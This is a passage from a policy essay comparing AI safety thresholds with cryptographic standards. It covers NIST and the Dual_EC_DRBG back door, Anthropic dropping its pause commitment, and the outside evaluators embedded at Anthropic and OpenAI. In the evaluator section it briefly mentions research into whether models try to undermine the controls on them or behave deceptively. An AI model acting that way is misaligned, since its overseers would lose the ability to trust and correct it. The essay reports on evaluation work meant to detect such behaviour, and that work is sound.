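Standards bodies are also less independent than they look. NIST postponed its deadlines for 1024-bit and 2048-bit RSA largely to suit the organisations that had to migrate. It also relies on the NSA, which has an interest in breaking codes. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had built in a back door, and NIST withdrew the method the following year. Two Microsoft researchers had been able to warn of a possible back door in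 2007 because the specification was public.

The events of December 2026 show the same dependence. Soghoian observes that NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, but its only statement does not seem to address the weaknesses that AI companies disclosed privately. The most useful technical information has come from the NSA. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any future findings.

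A standards body for AI thresholds would probably depend on intelligence agencies in a similar way, since those agencies know the most about weapons and cyberattacks. The Dual_EC_DRBG case suggests that publishing the method matters as much as who writes it. Publishing would be harder for AI companies than it is for cryptographers, because a detailed test for dangerous biology may be dangerous to release.

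### A promise its author could withdraw

A company that sets its own limits can also change them. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

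This argument has no equivalent in cryptography. A bank that chooses longer keys is safer no matter what other banks do, but a developer that pauses alone delays a dangerous ability only until another developer reaches it. The open-weight lag suggests that in cybersecurity the delay would last only months.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, told *Time* that he understood the reasoning but worried that moving away from fixed thresholds could let the danger grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. His worry applies whether or not a lone pause would work. Competitors' actions may be a good reason for a company to keep developing a dangerous model, but they have no bearing on whether the model is dangerous. A company that decides both whether a model is dangerous and whether to keep developing it may be tempted to let one answer influence the other.

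SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Six METR employees now have access comparable to that of Anthropic's staff, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish.

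A developer can still redact the evidence in an outside review. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot recalculate the result as they could with Lenstra and Verheul's key sizes.

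OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organisations. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

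Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the "employee-like" access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Under the conditions he quotes for Apollo, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

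In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that talking with staff helps evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly leaving Apollo unable to reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

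These evaluators are mostly looking at models in training or internal use, and at how the company monitors them. As announced, none of the assessments includes retesting a model already on sale to see whether new elicitation puts it past a threshold. Retesting requires tests that someone else can repeat a year later. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, also says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

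A threshold decision also needs a reviewer that can enforce its conclusions. An embedded evaluator can publish a warning, but the developer still decides whether to change its own earlier finding. The European Commission can test a model itself and restrict its sale, so it could overrule an outdated finding for a hosted model. If the weights have been published, the Commission could act against the company, but people would keep their copies.
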